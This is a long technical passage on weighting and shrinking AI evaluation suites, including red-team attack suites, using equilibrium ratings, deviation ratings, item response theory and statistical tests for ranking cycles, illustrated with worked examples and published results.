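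Even an exact copy of an item can change the ratings if the evaluator picks the optimal strategy with the highest entropy. Suppose one model scores 0.5 on both of two items, a second scores 0.3 and 0.1, and a third scores 0.1 and 0.3. The first model is best under any weights, so all item weights are optimal. The highest-entropy strategy gives each item a weight of one half, and the other two models tie at 0.2. If a copy of the first item is added, each of the three items gets a weight of one third, and the second model leads the third by 0.233 to 0.167. The value of the game and the top model don't change, but the claim by Balduzzi and colleagues that copies never affect the ratings is false for the lower-ranked models. Liu and colleagues identify the same weakness in ordinary entropy and replace it with a measure that counts a group of copies as one choice. For exact copies, merging identical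 columns before solving the game is enough.

So whether copies should count depends on who controls the suite. If anyone can submit items, counting copies lets the most active contributors set the weights. If a small team designs the suite, it can repeat an item to show that the item is important, but there are clearer ways to do that.

One option is to set minimum weights. If a regulator requires I4 to count for at least 10%, the item player's program gains the constraint $y_4 \ge 0.1$ and remains linear. The other three items then get 0.3 each, and the value rises to 0.63. A minimum can also apply to the total weight of all items on one hazard, in which case further copies still add nothing.

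The evaluator can also build severity into the scores. Suppose a successful attack with I1 does twice as much harm as one with any other item. The evaluator doubles each failure rate on I1, and the item player now maximises expected harm. But the weight of I1 falls from a third to a fifth, because the model player now mostly avoids model A, the only model that is weak against I1. The removal test still shows that I1 matters more than before. Removing I1 reduces the expected harm from 0.48 to 0.20, while removing I2 reduces it only to 0.40.

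## Weighting items by how well they separate models

Suppose the four-item suite is extended with an attack, I7, that no model ever withstands. I7 then gets all the weight and the value of the game falls to 0, so A, B and C tie with each other and with any model that fails every attack in the suite. This correctly describes the worst case, and a regulator would want to know that such an attack exists, but the tie doesn't help a buyer choose between the models.

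A very hard item can be more misleading than an impossible one, because the game then picks a winner. If A, B and C withstood I7 2%, 1% and 0% of the time, I7 would still take all the weight, and A would come first because of that 2%. Deleting the items that every model always fails wouldn't remove I7, because A and B sometimes withstand it. Marris and colleagues therefore change the item player's objective.

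### Adding a third player

In their version, two players each choose a model and a third chooses an item. If the model players choose $i$ and $k$ and the item player chooses $j$, the payoffs are

$$S_{ij} - S_{kj}, \qquad S_{kj} - S_{ij}, \qquad |S_{ij} - S_{kj}|.$$

The game rewards each model player for outscoring the other, and the item player for a large score difference in either direction. The item player gets no reward for an item that all models pass or all models fail.

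The table below applies this to all seven items from the running example. Suppose both model players choose A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. Exactly one of them chooses A with probability 4/9. When that happens, I1 separates the two models by 0.6, so choosing I1 earns 0.267 on average.

| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C | Expected separation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 1/6 |
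| I5 (copy of I1) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 1/6 |
| I2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 1/3 |
| I3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.267 | 1/3 |
| I6 (average of I2 and I3) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.133 | 0 |
| I4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| I7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is an equilibrium. Every model averages 0.6 under the item weights, so neither model player gains by switching, and no item earns more than 0.267. I7 no longer affects the comparison.

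In the two-player game, I6 could replace both I2 and I3, although B and C then looked identical. But here I6 scores only half as much as either, because averaging two items on which different models fail shrinks the differences between the models.

This weighting is risky for a red-team suite. I4 and I7 both get a weight of zero, although attack I4 almost never works and attack I7 always does. An evaluator who uses separation weights should separately list the attacks that defeat every model.

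### The king and the rebel

With two model players, both may choose the same model, and then no item separates their choices. In Fu and colleagues' results for three versions of Qwen3-8B, counting individual attempts, ThinkSafe beats OPSA by 4.2 points on iterative search and loses to it by less than a point on each of the other three attacks. The original model is behind both on all four. In one equilibrium, both model players choose ThinkSafe and the item player chooses iterative search. In another, both choose OPSA and the item player chooses human-written templates, where OPSA is slightly ahead. The item player earns zero in both cases and has no reason to switch. Either ThinkSafe or OPSA can therefore come first, and the weights don't show which attack separates them.

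Liu and colleagues prevent this with an asymmetric rule. They call one model player the king and the other the rebel. If the rebel picks the same model as the king, it receives −1, the worst payoff in the game. In the Qwen3 example, both of the equilibria above disappear, because the rebel would switch to another model. In one equilibrium that does exist, the king picks ThinkSafe, the rebel picks OPSA and the item player picks iterative search. Swapping the two models doesn't give another equilibrium. The item player would still prefer iterative search, where OPSA loses, so the king would switch to ThinkSafe. Each model's final rating is the one it receives as a choice for the king.

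Liu and colleagues compared 17 models on the 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a collection chosen to separate leading models. The payoffs came from preferences instead of scores. For each prompt and pair of models, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the two answers eight times, four times in each order, on a scale from −1 to 1. On the original prompts, which were reasonably balanced, the resulting ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models one or two places higher or lower.

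### Choosing among many equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value and any of them protects the player who uses it, so it hardly matters which one we find. Neither property holds with three players. The game is no longer zero-sum, since the king and the item player both gain when the king wins clearly. Liu and colleagues compare this to driving on the left or on the right. Both are equilibria, but a driver who follows one while everybody else follows the other is in danger.

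Liu and colleagues' game has at least 80 equilibria in which no player randomises. One arises when, on some prompt, one model beats all 16 others as clearly as the scale allows. The king and the prompt player then already have the highest possible payoff, and the rebel loses equally badly whichever model it chooses. Liu and colleagues list five combinations of a prompt and a king, each with 16 possible rebels. The king is Gemini 1.5 Pro in two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash in one. An evaluator who found one of these equilibria would base the whole ranking on a single prompt.

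To choose an equilibrium in a principled way, they start with players who pay almost no attention to their payoffs and make them gradually more responsive. At each stage, player $i$ chooses the mixed strategy

$$x_i = \arg\max_{z}\; \big[\,u_i(z, x_{-i}) - \tau\, D(z \,\|\, t_i)\,\big],$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected payoff against the others' strategies $x_{-i}$, and $D$ measures how far $z$ is from a starting strategy $t_i$. When $\tau$ is large, everyone stays near the starting strategy. As $\tau$ falls towards zero, only the payoffs matter and the strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Following this path nearly always leads to a single equilibrium.

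The usual starting strategy gives every choice the same probability, which brings back the problem of copies. If one of two distinct items appears nine times in the suite, the path starts with 90% of the weight on it and may end at a different equilibrium. Liu and colleagues therefore start from the strategy with the highest affinity entropy, a measure of spread that takes similarity into account. In the form they used, it is

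$$H(x) = 1 - \sum_i (Ux)_i^2,$$

where the matrix $U$ shares each item's probability among the items that resemble it. If the only similar items are exact copies, this simplifies to

$$H(x) = 1 - \sum_c m_c^2,$$

where $m_c$ is the total probability of a group of copies. This is highest when every group has the same total, however the probability is divided inside the group. The item with nine copies then starts at 50%, just as it would with one.

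In principle, affinity entropy can also discount near-copies, because similarity ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how much two items' payoffs differ. But with the setting Liu and colleagues used, similarity drops very quickly as payoffs diverge. Two otherwise identical prompts would have a similarity of about 0.001 if the judge's average preference between a single pair of models differed by the smallest possible step. In practice, then, the starting strategy merged only exact copies, and a reworded prompt would almost certainly have counted as new.

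Liu and colleagues also searched for other equilibria with ratings as different as possible and found 127. They then considered what would happen if each player followed a different one of the 128 equilibria. The equilibrium their method had selected was the least risky, meaning that the players' total payoff was highest. Lower risk is a recognised reason for players to settle on an equilibrium, but it doesn't imply that the equilibrium ranks the models more accurately than the others do.

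### An item's rating and its weight

In the game, an item's rating is its expected separation at equilibrium (up to a constant), and its weight is the probability that the item player chooses it. In the seven-item table, I1, I2 and I5 have the same rating, but I1 and I5 each have half the weight of I2 because they split one item's weight between them. The rating measures how well an item separates the top models on its own, while the weight also depends on whether other items in the suite separate them in the same way.

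In their Arena-Hard experiment with copied prompts, Liu and colleagues found that highly rated prompts usually had more weight unless they were copies. A small subset of the prompts largely determined the model ratings. Someone shortening a suite could start with the highest-rated prompts but would have to check for copies, since the top ten might all be the same prompt.

A simpler way to measure separation, without solving a game, is to average the differences over all pairs of models. This can pick the wrong items because it counts weak models as much as strong ones. In the Qwen3 results, human-written templates separate the three models by 20.5 points on average and iterative search by 14.1, but the templates mainly separate the weak original model from the other two. The two stronger models differ by 0.7 points on templates and 4.2 on iterative search.

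Liu and colleagues simulated what could happen if developers relied on such averages. Their artificial models and prompts had varying amounts of several independent skills. At each step, they added the best of 64 random prompts and a model that ranked first in the current ratings. When they used Elo ratings for models and average separation for prompts, the models and prompts became concentrated on a few skills over 32 trials. When they used equilibrium ratings for both, the models and prompts stayed more varied, because once the top models had matched each other on a skill, prompts about it received low ratings. Real developers care about more than one leaderboard, so the effect is probably weaker outside the simulation.

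### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues avoid having to choose an equilibrium. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which the players' choices may depend on one another. Imagine a mediator who draws a model for each model player and an item, using probabilities that everyone knows. Before the draw, each player can either promise to follow it or commit to one fixed choice. The mediator's distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if nobody would gain by committing. Write $\sigma(a)$ for the probability of the combination of choices $a$, $G_p$ for the payoff of player $p$, and $a_{-p}$ for the other players' choices. The gain from committing to $a'$ is

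$$\delta_p(a') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[\,G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\,\big],$$

and it must be zero or less for every player and every choice. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this, but so do many distributions in which the choices are linked. These conditions are linear in $\sigma$, so linear programming can handle them even with three players.

The ratings come from a sequence of linear programs. The first finds the distribution that minimises the largest gain. Choices whose gains cannot be reduced below this level receive it as their rating. The next program keeps those gains fixed and minimises the largest of the others, and so on until every model and item has a rating. A rating is therefore never above zero, and a very negative rating means that a player would do badly to commit to that choice.

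For items I1 to I4 and I7, two programs are enough. The best the mediator can do is to draw I1, I2 or I3 with equal probability and then proceed as follows:

- With probability 0.6, it gives both model players the same model, one that scores 0.8 on the item.
- With probability 0.4, it gives one of them the model that scores 0.2 on the item and the other a model that scores 0.8. Chance decides who gets which.

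A model player who follows the draw scores $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.68$ on average. Any fixed model would score 0.6, so each model's rating is −0.08. The item player earns $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ by following the draw. Committing to I1 would earn 0.16, because the two models differ 40% of the time and one of them is A in two thirds of those cases. I1, I2 and I3 are therefore also rated −0.08. The second program rates I4 and I7 at −0.24, since committing to either would earn nothing.

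Several distributions can lead to the same gains, but the gains are unique, so Marris and colleagues base the ratings on them. Copying an item or model only repeats a condition already in the program, so it leaves all other ratings unchanged, and no special entropy is needed.

### Four models tied on LiveBench

LiveBench tests language models on 18 tasks, such as writing code and solving word puzzles. Marris and colleagues took its scores from August 2024 and used the difference between two models' scores on a task as the payoff. Plain averages and Elo ratings were almost identical, but deviation ratings put four models in a tie for first place.

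| Model | Where it did well |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Code generation |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Summarising |
| GPT-4o | Connections, a word puzzle |
| Llama 3.1 405B | "Other" |

The last label appears to combine all the tasks outside the four that mattered most, so Llama's strength is less specific than the other three. Marris and colleagues consider the tie a fair description of the results, because a reader can't rank models with different strengths without deciding which tasks matter more. If one model had been best on every task, no other model could have received a higher rating.

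Models can tie under one kind of equilibrium but not another. When Liu and colleagues calculated a coarse correlated equilibrium for their Arena-Hard data, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro shared first place. With the same answers, prompts and judge, the Nash equilibrium put Gemini 1.5 Pro alone at the top and separated the other two. A tie for first place in one of these rankings therefore doesn't prove that the models are equally good, and a sole winner may not be the sole winner under a different method.

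Marris and colleagues also compared the two-player and three-player games on newer Atari results than Balduzzi and colleagues had used. Four programs tied for first in the two-player game. In the three-player game, Agent57, MuZero and a version of R2D2 tied for first, and each did much better than the others on one or two games. The human player, 18th of 20 by plain average, was seventh in the three-player game. This comparison can't show the main advantage of adding a third player, however, because the scores were rescaled so that the best player on each game got 1 and the worst got 0, which left no game that everyone failed.

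### Later work and the cost of full tables

All the language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and no published study appears to have applied deviation ratings to newer ones. Some of the same researchers have since worked on methods that need less data. Game Arena, a platform on which language models play games against each other, uses a Bradley-Terry rating. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform gives each of its ten games the same total weight, however many times the models have played it. This stops the most-played game from dominating the rating, but a skill tested by two games still counts twice.

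One reason to choose a simpler method is that a full table requires many judgments. Seventeen models make 136 pairs, and Liu and colleagues collected eight judgments per pair on each of 500 prompts, for a total of 544,000. An 18th model would add 68,000. Liu and colleagues say their method can handle tens of thousands of prompts on ordinary hardware, so filling in the table is likely to be a bigger obstacle than solving the game.

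Plomecka and colleagues request fewer games between two models once the ratings order them with more than 95% confidence, which saved about 62% of games. This method is less suitable for finding cycles, because the confidence is based on the ratings and not on the pair's own results. In the earlier cycle of 70%, 60% and 60%, the ratings place A above C although C usually beats A. With enough data, confidence in that order would exceed 95% and the scheduler would stop comparing the two.

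Incomplete tables also weaken protection against copies. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) studies how to rank competitors when an evaluator can run only some of the comparisons. It added eight near-copies to a group of eight competitors and measured how well various methods ranked the original eight. Errors generally increased, especially near the top of the ranking, probably because the same number of comparisons had to cover twice as many competitors.

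Red-team suites avoid much of this work. If every model already has a resistance score on every item, the payoffs are subtractions, as in the LiveBench analysis, and nobody has to compare answers in pairs. The calculation is larger than in the two-player game but still manageable. For eight models and 264 prompts, the mediator's distribution has 16,896 probabilities, and the calculation requires solving at most 280 linear programs, compared with one for the two-player game.

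Weighting prompts by their text takes less computation, because it can be done before testing any model. In *Spectral Ratings*, Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues (2026) convert each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and reduce the weight of prompts whose vectors point in similar directions. This limits the effect of copies but doesn't remove it. If a prompt is unlike any other in the suite and the regularisation setting is 1, ten copies have a combined weight 1.8 times that of a single copy, and no number of copies can reach twice that weight. Kaisers and colleagues tested the method on HELM's MMLU results and found many near-duplicate questions. The weights depend only on wording, so they can't show which prompts separate the best models. For example, two attacks with similar wording might have very different success rates.

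### One judge and a harder explanation

Liu and colleagues warn that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was both judge and competitor, may have preferred its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests that such preferences are smaller than they look. When a judge had answered a question incorrectly, it was about as uncertain in voting on another model's answers as on its own, and the apparent bias fell sharply when the study used the other model as a baseline. Much of the apparent bias may therefore be ordinary error on hard questions.

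Ordinary error can still distort separation weights. If a judge consistently misreads one kind of answer, the prompts that produce such answers will seem to separate the models well, and the item player will favour them. Evaluators can check for this by solving the game with a second judge and seeing whether the same prompts receive weight. Repeating the judgment with the first judge doesn't help, because that judge will make the same mistake again.

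The results are also harder to explain than an average or a worst case. In the two-player game, an evaluator can say that a particular mixture of models withstands at least 60% of attempts on any item in the suite. The three-player game gives no such guarantee, because its ratings describe gains and losses relative to an equilibrium.

Both groups try to make the ratings easier to interpret by splitting each one into contributions. Marris and colleagues split them by task, which is how they identified the strengths of the four tied models. Liu and colleagues split the ratings of their three tied leading models by opponent and found that each gained most from comparisons with other models by the same developer. They suspect that developers tend to release models that compare well with their own earlier ones. Comparisons with the Llama and Mistral families lowered all three ratings, and an evaluator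 could investigate why by reading the prompts on which the leading models lost.

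## Whether a reduced item set works for new models

The removal test covers only the models already tested. Suppose an evaluator dropped I4 from the four-item suite because A, B and C all withstand it 90% of the time, and then a fourth model arrives:

| | I1 | I2 | I3 | I4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.675 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.675 |
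| Model C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.675 |
| Model D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.700 |

D scores 0.9 on each of I1 to I3. The model player always chooses D, and the value of the game is 0.9, but an attacker who tries I4 against D succeeds nine times in ten.

With I4 in the suite, the model player chooses D with probability 3/11 and each other model with probability 8/33. This mixture scores about 0.68 on every item. The item player gives I4 a weight of 3/11 and splits the rest equally, so every model also averages about 0.68. The value of the game is therefore about 0.68, and I4 has become indispensable.

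Plain averages and pairwise wins don't reveal the problem even if the evaluator keeps I4. D has the highest average and beats each of the others on three of the four items, so it is the Condorcet winner with or without I4.

A new model can cause this without being better overall. With only A and B tested, the value would have been 0.5, with the weight split equally between I1 and I2, and I3 would have been redundant. Model C has the same average as A and B but scores 0.8 on both I1 and I2. C would be the only winner on the two-item suite, with a value of 0.8, but the value is 0.6 when I3 is included.

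Some new models can't change the value, and the evaluator can recognise them by running only the weighted items. Let $y$ be optimal item weights for the old models and $v$ the old value. If the new model's weighted score under $y$ is at most $v$, every model still scores at most $v$ under these weights. The model player can still guarantee $v$ with the old strategy, so the value stays the same in both the full suite and the reduced one. D doesn't meet this condition because its weighted score is 0.9 and the old value was 0.6.

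The check protects the value of the game, but it doesn't show that the new model is safe. A model that scored 0.6 on I1 to I3 and 0 on I4 would pass the check.

### Item response theory and Fisher information

Most methods for shortening test suites come from statistics and have a different aim. Item response theory, long used in educational testing, estimates an overall ability for each test taker from their results on items of varying difficulty. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, apply it to safety tests. In their version, the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ responds safely to an item is

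$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$, which is positive, is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty responds safely half the time. The larger $a$ is, the faster this probability rises with ability.

Fisher information measures how much the result on an item narrows down the model's ability. For this formula it is

$$I(\theta) = a^2\, P(\theta)\,(1 - P(\theta)).$$

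An item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2 gives these values:

| Ability | Chance of a safe response | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The item is most informative about a model whose response is hardest to predict. A model with ability 3 will almost certainly respond safely, so a safe response from it provides little information.

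The standard error of the ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty-five such items give a standard error of 0.2 for a model with ability 1 but 0.75 for a model with ability 3. An item with the same difficulty and a discrimination of 0.5 provides a sixteenth of the information at ability 1, so an evaluator would need 400 of them to reach 0.2. The LessWrong post *Enough is enough* points out that adding up information this way works only if ability alone links a model's results on different items. Real items often overlap, in which case each further item adds less information.

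Selecting items by Fisher information therefore makes it possible to estimate one overall ability with few items, while the game finds the items that determine the worst case. The two methods differ most on an attack that defeats every model. Such an attack has almost no Fisher information, because every model's result is known in advance, but it receives all the weight in the game. Both methods would drop I4 after testing A, B and C. Spagliardi and colleagues also begin by discarding items whose results barely vary. With the numbers of models they tested, these are the items on which every model had the same result. If a later model were the first to fail one of them, testing it on their subset wouldn't reveal the failure.

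The formula also cannot describe D. When $a$ is positive for every item, the model with the higher ability must have the better chance on all of them, but D does better than A on three items and much worse on the fourth. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can refuse direct requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. They suggest using several abilities per model in future.

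How often real items break this rule depends on which models one compares. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six models by their overall performance on a benchmark and collected 20 answers from each model to every question. They flagged questions on which stronger models did significantly worse than weaker ones, at the 5% level. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they flagged 3.8% of questions when comparing six sizes of Qwen2.5, and 28.1% when comparing six models from several families. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they flagged about half or more with every group of models. Some flagged questions had faulty content or scoring, but that can't explain why the GSM8K figure was about seven times as high for the mixed group as for Qwen2.5. An evaluator who selects items using a single family of models may therefore miss weaknesses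 that only other families have.

### Tests on models left out of the selection

Spagliardi and colleagues tested their method properly, on models that had played no part in selecting the items. For each of six safety benchmarks, they set aside ten models at random, used the others to fit the formula and select prompts, and then ranked the ten on the selected prompts. They repeated this 70 to 100 times and measured how well the rankings matched those from the full benchmark, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. They tried an adaptive method, which chooses each prompt according to the model's earlier responses, and several fixed sets. The fixed set in this table adds, at each step, the prompt that most reduces the standard errors:

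| Benchmark | Models used for selection | Prompts used | Adaptive | Fixed set | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 72 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 67 | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 67 | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 67 | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| WMDP (biology) | 19 | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
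| SafetyBench | 19 | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The fixed set clearly beat random prompts on three benchmarks. Random selection is inefficient on Anthropic Red Team because 67 of the 77 models respond safely to more than 95% of prompts. A model that fails 1% of the prompts has about a 60% chance of passing all 51 in a random sample, so many models tie. But on AIR-Bench, the fixed set's advantage had nearly disappeared once the sets reached 50 prompts, less than 1% of the benchmark.

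The fixed set did no better than random prompts on the two benchmarks where only 19 models were available for selecting prompts. This may be because 19 models are too few to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of thousands of items, or because these two benchmarks, unlike the others, are multiple-choice. On SafetyBench, item response theory did help with a very small budget of 19 prompts, reaching a correlation of about 0.71, compared with 0.46 for random prompts.

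*cua-speedrun* (2026) also suggests that having few models is a problem. It tested ways to select 32 of OSWorld's 295 tasks for AI agents that operate a computer. Each of nine agents was left out in turn, and tasks were selected using only the other eight agents' results. Selection inspired by item response theory predicted the ninth agent's score with an average error of 8.1 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for random tasks and 4.4 for the best method. Most red-team comparisons involve about as few models. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) favour a method that picks questions related to the overall score but not to each other. It predicted scores well with results from 30 models, but it too did poorly with very few.

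A correlation of 0.90 can also coexist with a sizable ranking error. Among ten models, swapping the first and fourth and leaving the rest in place still gives 0.89. All these tests also measure whether the subset reproduces the ranking or score from the full suite's average. In the example with model D, a suite without I4 would reproduce that ranking perfectly, with D first and the other three level, but would omit the attack that D almost never withstands.

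### Recovering a ranking of the same models

Two other studies tested items on the same models used to select them, so their results don't show whether the items would work for new models. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the abilities of 18 leading models and the properties of the test items, using both right-or-wrong answers and scores for open-ended ones. In coding, mathematics and a mixed set of other subjects, the 10% of items with the most Fisher information produced a ranking that had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the full ranking. That is 60 items instead of 600 in coding and 40 instead of 400 in mathematics. With 30% of items, the correlation was at least 0.99.

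These figures show that the full set contained a lot of repetition for those 18 models. But Li and colleagues fixed the item properties at their full-data estimates, so the subset already reflected every model's results on every item. They advise recalculating the subset as models improve. They also suggest retiring the least informative items, which is reasonable for a leaderboard but would remove I4 from a red-team suite.

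Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, obtained a less favourable result with 12 models and 29,309 items. He selected between 50 and 1,000 items by Fisher information, using either the best estimate of each item's difficulty or an average over the uncertainty in it. He compared both methods with random selection under two ways of scoring the models, making 20 comparisons in total. Random selection reproduced the full ranking better on average in 19 of them, and selection by Fisher information was better by 0.001 in the other.

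Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the test being easy, because the same fitted formula produced the full ranking and scored the subsets. This explains why random items did well, but not why the selected ones did worse. A likelier reason is that the information an item gives depends on the model's ability. When he used the best estimates, 88% of items gave almost no information at the strongest model's ability, so a set chosen for one level of ability may work poorly for models at another. Averaging over the uncertainty reduced this figure to 6.5% and improved most of the selections, which fits that explanation.

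### When new models are better than the old ones

Testing a subset on randomly held-out models can overstate its reliability, because those models resemble the ones used to select it, while new models are often stronger. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 ways of predicting a full score from part of a benchmark, across 19 benchmarks. Accuracy fell markedly when the new models were stronger than those used for fitting, and few methods then beat the plain average on a random sample. Their own method beat it consistently, but only modestly. They conclude that prediction fails where it is most needed, on new models whose abilities are still unknown.

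Reduced item sets seem to predict new models' rankings better than their scores. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested subsets of items from eight benchmarks. With the best method for each benchmark, the rank correlation averaged 0.95 when he left out one agent at a time and 0.90 when he predicted agents submitted later from those submitted earlier. The share of the variation in scores that the subsets explained fell more, from 90% to 71%. This is a problem for red-teaming, where a statement such as "this model withstands 90% of attacks" concerns the score itself. Ndzomga advises against using reduced suites for such claims.

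Ndzomga's preferred rule is to keep the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents completed. He compared it with random selection and with a greedy method, which adds whichever task most improves predictions for the earlier agents. On Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, the average correlation across his tests was 0.92 for his rule, 0.81 for random tasks and 0.61 for the greedy method, which had fit the earlier agents too closely. However, he selected the tasks again before each new submission, using full results for all the earlier agents, so his results support only a subset that the evaluator keeps recalculating. He also warns that a sudden jump in ability can make the selected tasks useless.

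The simple rule drops the hardest tasks because they add mostly noise to a ranking. In a red-team suite, the hardest items are the attacks that work best, so an evaluator can't discard them as noise.

The most encouraging results for new models concern whole benchmarks, not single items. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from before each model's release and five of its own benchmark scores. The median error was 4.8 points. But rare, large errors barely affect a median, and predicting D's score on I4 from its other scores would produce such an error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also caution that a predictable benchmark may still be necessary, because running it can show where a model fails.

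Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, explains why prediction and the search for weaknesses favour different items. He found that the best set for prediction contains a benchmark similar to each one left out, and that this also worked well for models released later. A benchmark that resembles no other is a poor choice because it helps to predict only itself. In red-teaming, however, an attack unlike all the others may be the one that exposes a new model's weakness, and no other item can replace it.

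### Keeping a reduced set up to date

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether items selected by an equilibrium keep working for models left out of the selection. The Atari analyses discussed earlier suggest that they may not, since adding two players changed three of the four selected games. Fu and colleagues' results for three versions of Qwen3-8B are more favourable. If one selects attacks using any two versions, the selected attack still gives the correct value after adding the third, whether one counts attempts or requests. But the three versions are closely related, and under each way of counting, a single kind of attack determines the value for any two of them. A better test would use many unrelated models in order of release.

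Until someone runs such a test, an evaluator can use the reduced set for frequent checks and the full suite to confirm the results that matter:

1. Keep the full suite and run it on every model that anyone intends to deploy. This also guards against developers who train on a published subset.
2. Test other new versions on the weighted items and on a random sample of the rest. With 256 unweighted prompts, a sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of 13 prompts that a new version fails. If it fails only one, the chance is 8%.
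3. If a new version's weighted score is above the old value, add it to the reduced game and solve the game again. Then run the full suite on the models in the winning mixture.
4. If that mixture scores below the reduced game's value on any omitted item, put the lowest-scoring item back, fill in the other models' scores on it, and return to the previous step.

The last two steps give the correct value for the full suite once the winning mixture scores at least the reduced value on every omitted item. The mixture then guarantees that value on every item, and adding items cannot raise the value of the game. Only models in a winning mixture need to be run on the full suite, which saves a lot of work when there are many candidates. In the example, the winning mixture in the reduced game is D alone, with a value of 0.9. D scores 0.1 on I4, so I4 returns to the item set and the value falls to 0.68.

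Ndzomga would choose a new subset only when the rank correlation with a full run falls below 0.75. This trigger is too insensitive for a red-team suite, because the correlation would stay perfect when D arrived. Repeating the removal test whenever the winning mixture changes is safer, since a new model can make old items redundant and dropped ones indispensable. For example, a model that scored 0.95 on I1 to I3 and 0.92 on I4 would beat A, B and C on every item. All the weight would then move to I4, the only item the evaluator had dropped.

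## How measurement noise changes the result

Running the same suite a second time on the same models can change the winner, the item weights or the list of indispensable items. A model may withstand an attack on one attempt and fail on the next, and a judge may reverse a close decision.

Chance alone can produce a cycle. If three models are equally good and an independent coin toss decides each pair, they form a cycle one time in four. Ten such models form 120 groups of three, so on average 30 of those groups are cycles. The most that ten models can have is 40.

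A true order among the models makes false cycles rarer but doesn't rule them out. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, calculate how many to expect if each observed result contradicts the true order with probability $e$. A group of three can then form a cycle in two ways. Either the best model loses to the worst and the other two results are right, or the best model beats the worst and the other two results are wrong. The total probability is

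$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

With an error rate of 10%, ten models would show 10.8 cyclic triples on average, none of them real.

Coin tosses are the right baseline for chance cycles only if each pair of models is compared on different prompts. If all models take the same items, chance cycles are less common, and with pass/fail items they can't occur at all. Suppose each item puts three equally good models in a random order. If A beats B and B beats C on an item, A also beats C on that item, which makes it harder for C to beat A overall and complete a cycle. In a long suite, the chance of a cycle is about 8.8%, which gives an average of 10.5 cyclic triples for ten models.

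### Testing a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a win rate of 0.55. With $n$ independent comparisons per pair, the standard error of an even win rate is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A test at the 5% level accepts a win that is at least 1.64 standard errors above even. If 0.55 is also the true rate for each pair, the chances of confirming the cycle are:

| Comparisons per pair | Standard errors above even | Chance that one win passes | Chance that all three pass |
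|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 26% | 2% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 72% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 94% | 82% |

Each of the three wins has to pass the test separately, because there is no cycle if even one of them is really a loss. Pooling the results would hide a weak win. With 500 comparisons per pair, win rates of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.51 average far above 0.5, but the 0.51 is less than half a standard error from a tie. Testing the curl has the same problem, since the curl can be large even when there is no cycle.

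Requiring all three wins to pass also limits the chance of accepting a false cycle to 5%, without further correction. A false cycle contains at least one false win, and that win has at most a 5% chance of passing.

An evaluator who searches many models for cycles needs a stricter threshold. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and either model could win each pair, so there are 380 possible wins to test. If each win must be significant at the 0.05/380 level, which takes a lead of about 3.65 standard errors, the chance that any false win passes is at most 5%. The chance that any cycle built from the passing wins contains a false one is therefore also at most 5%. At this threshold, a win rate of 0.55 needs more than 1,300 comparisons to pass.

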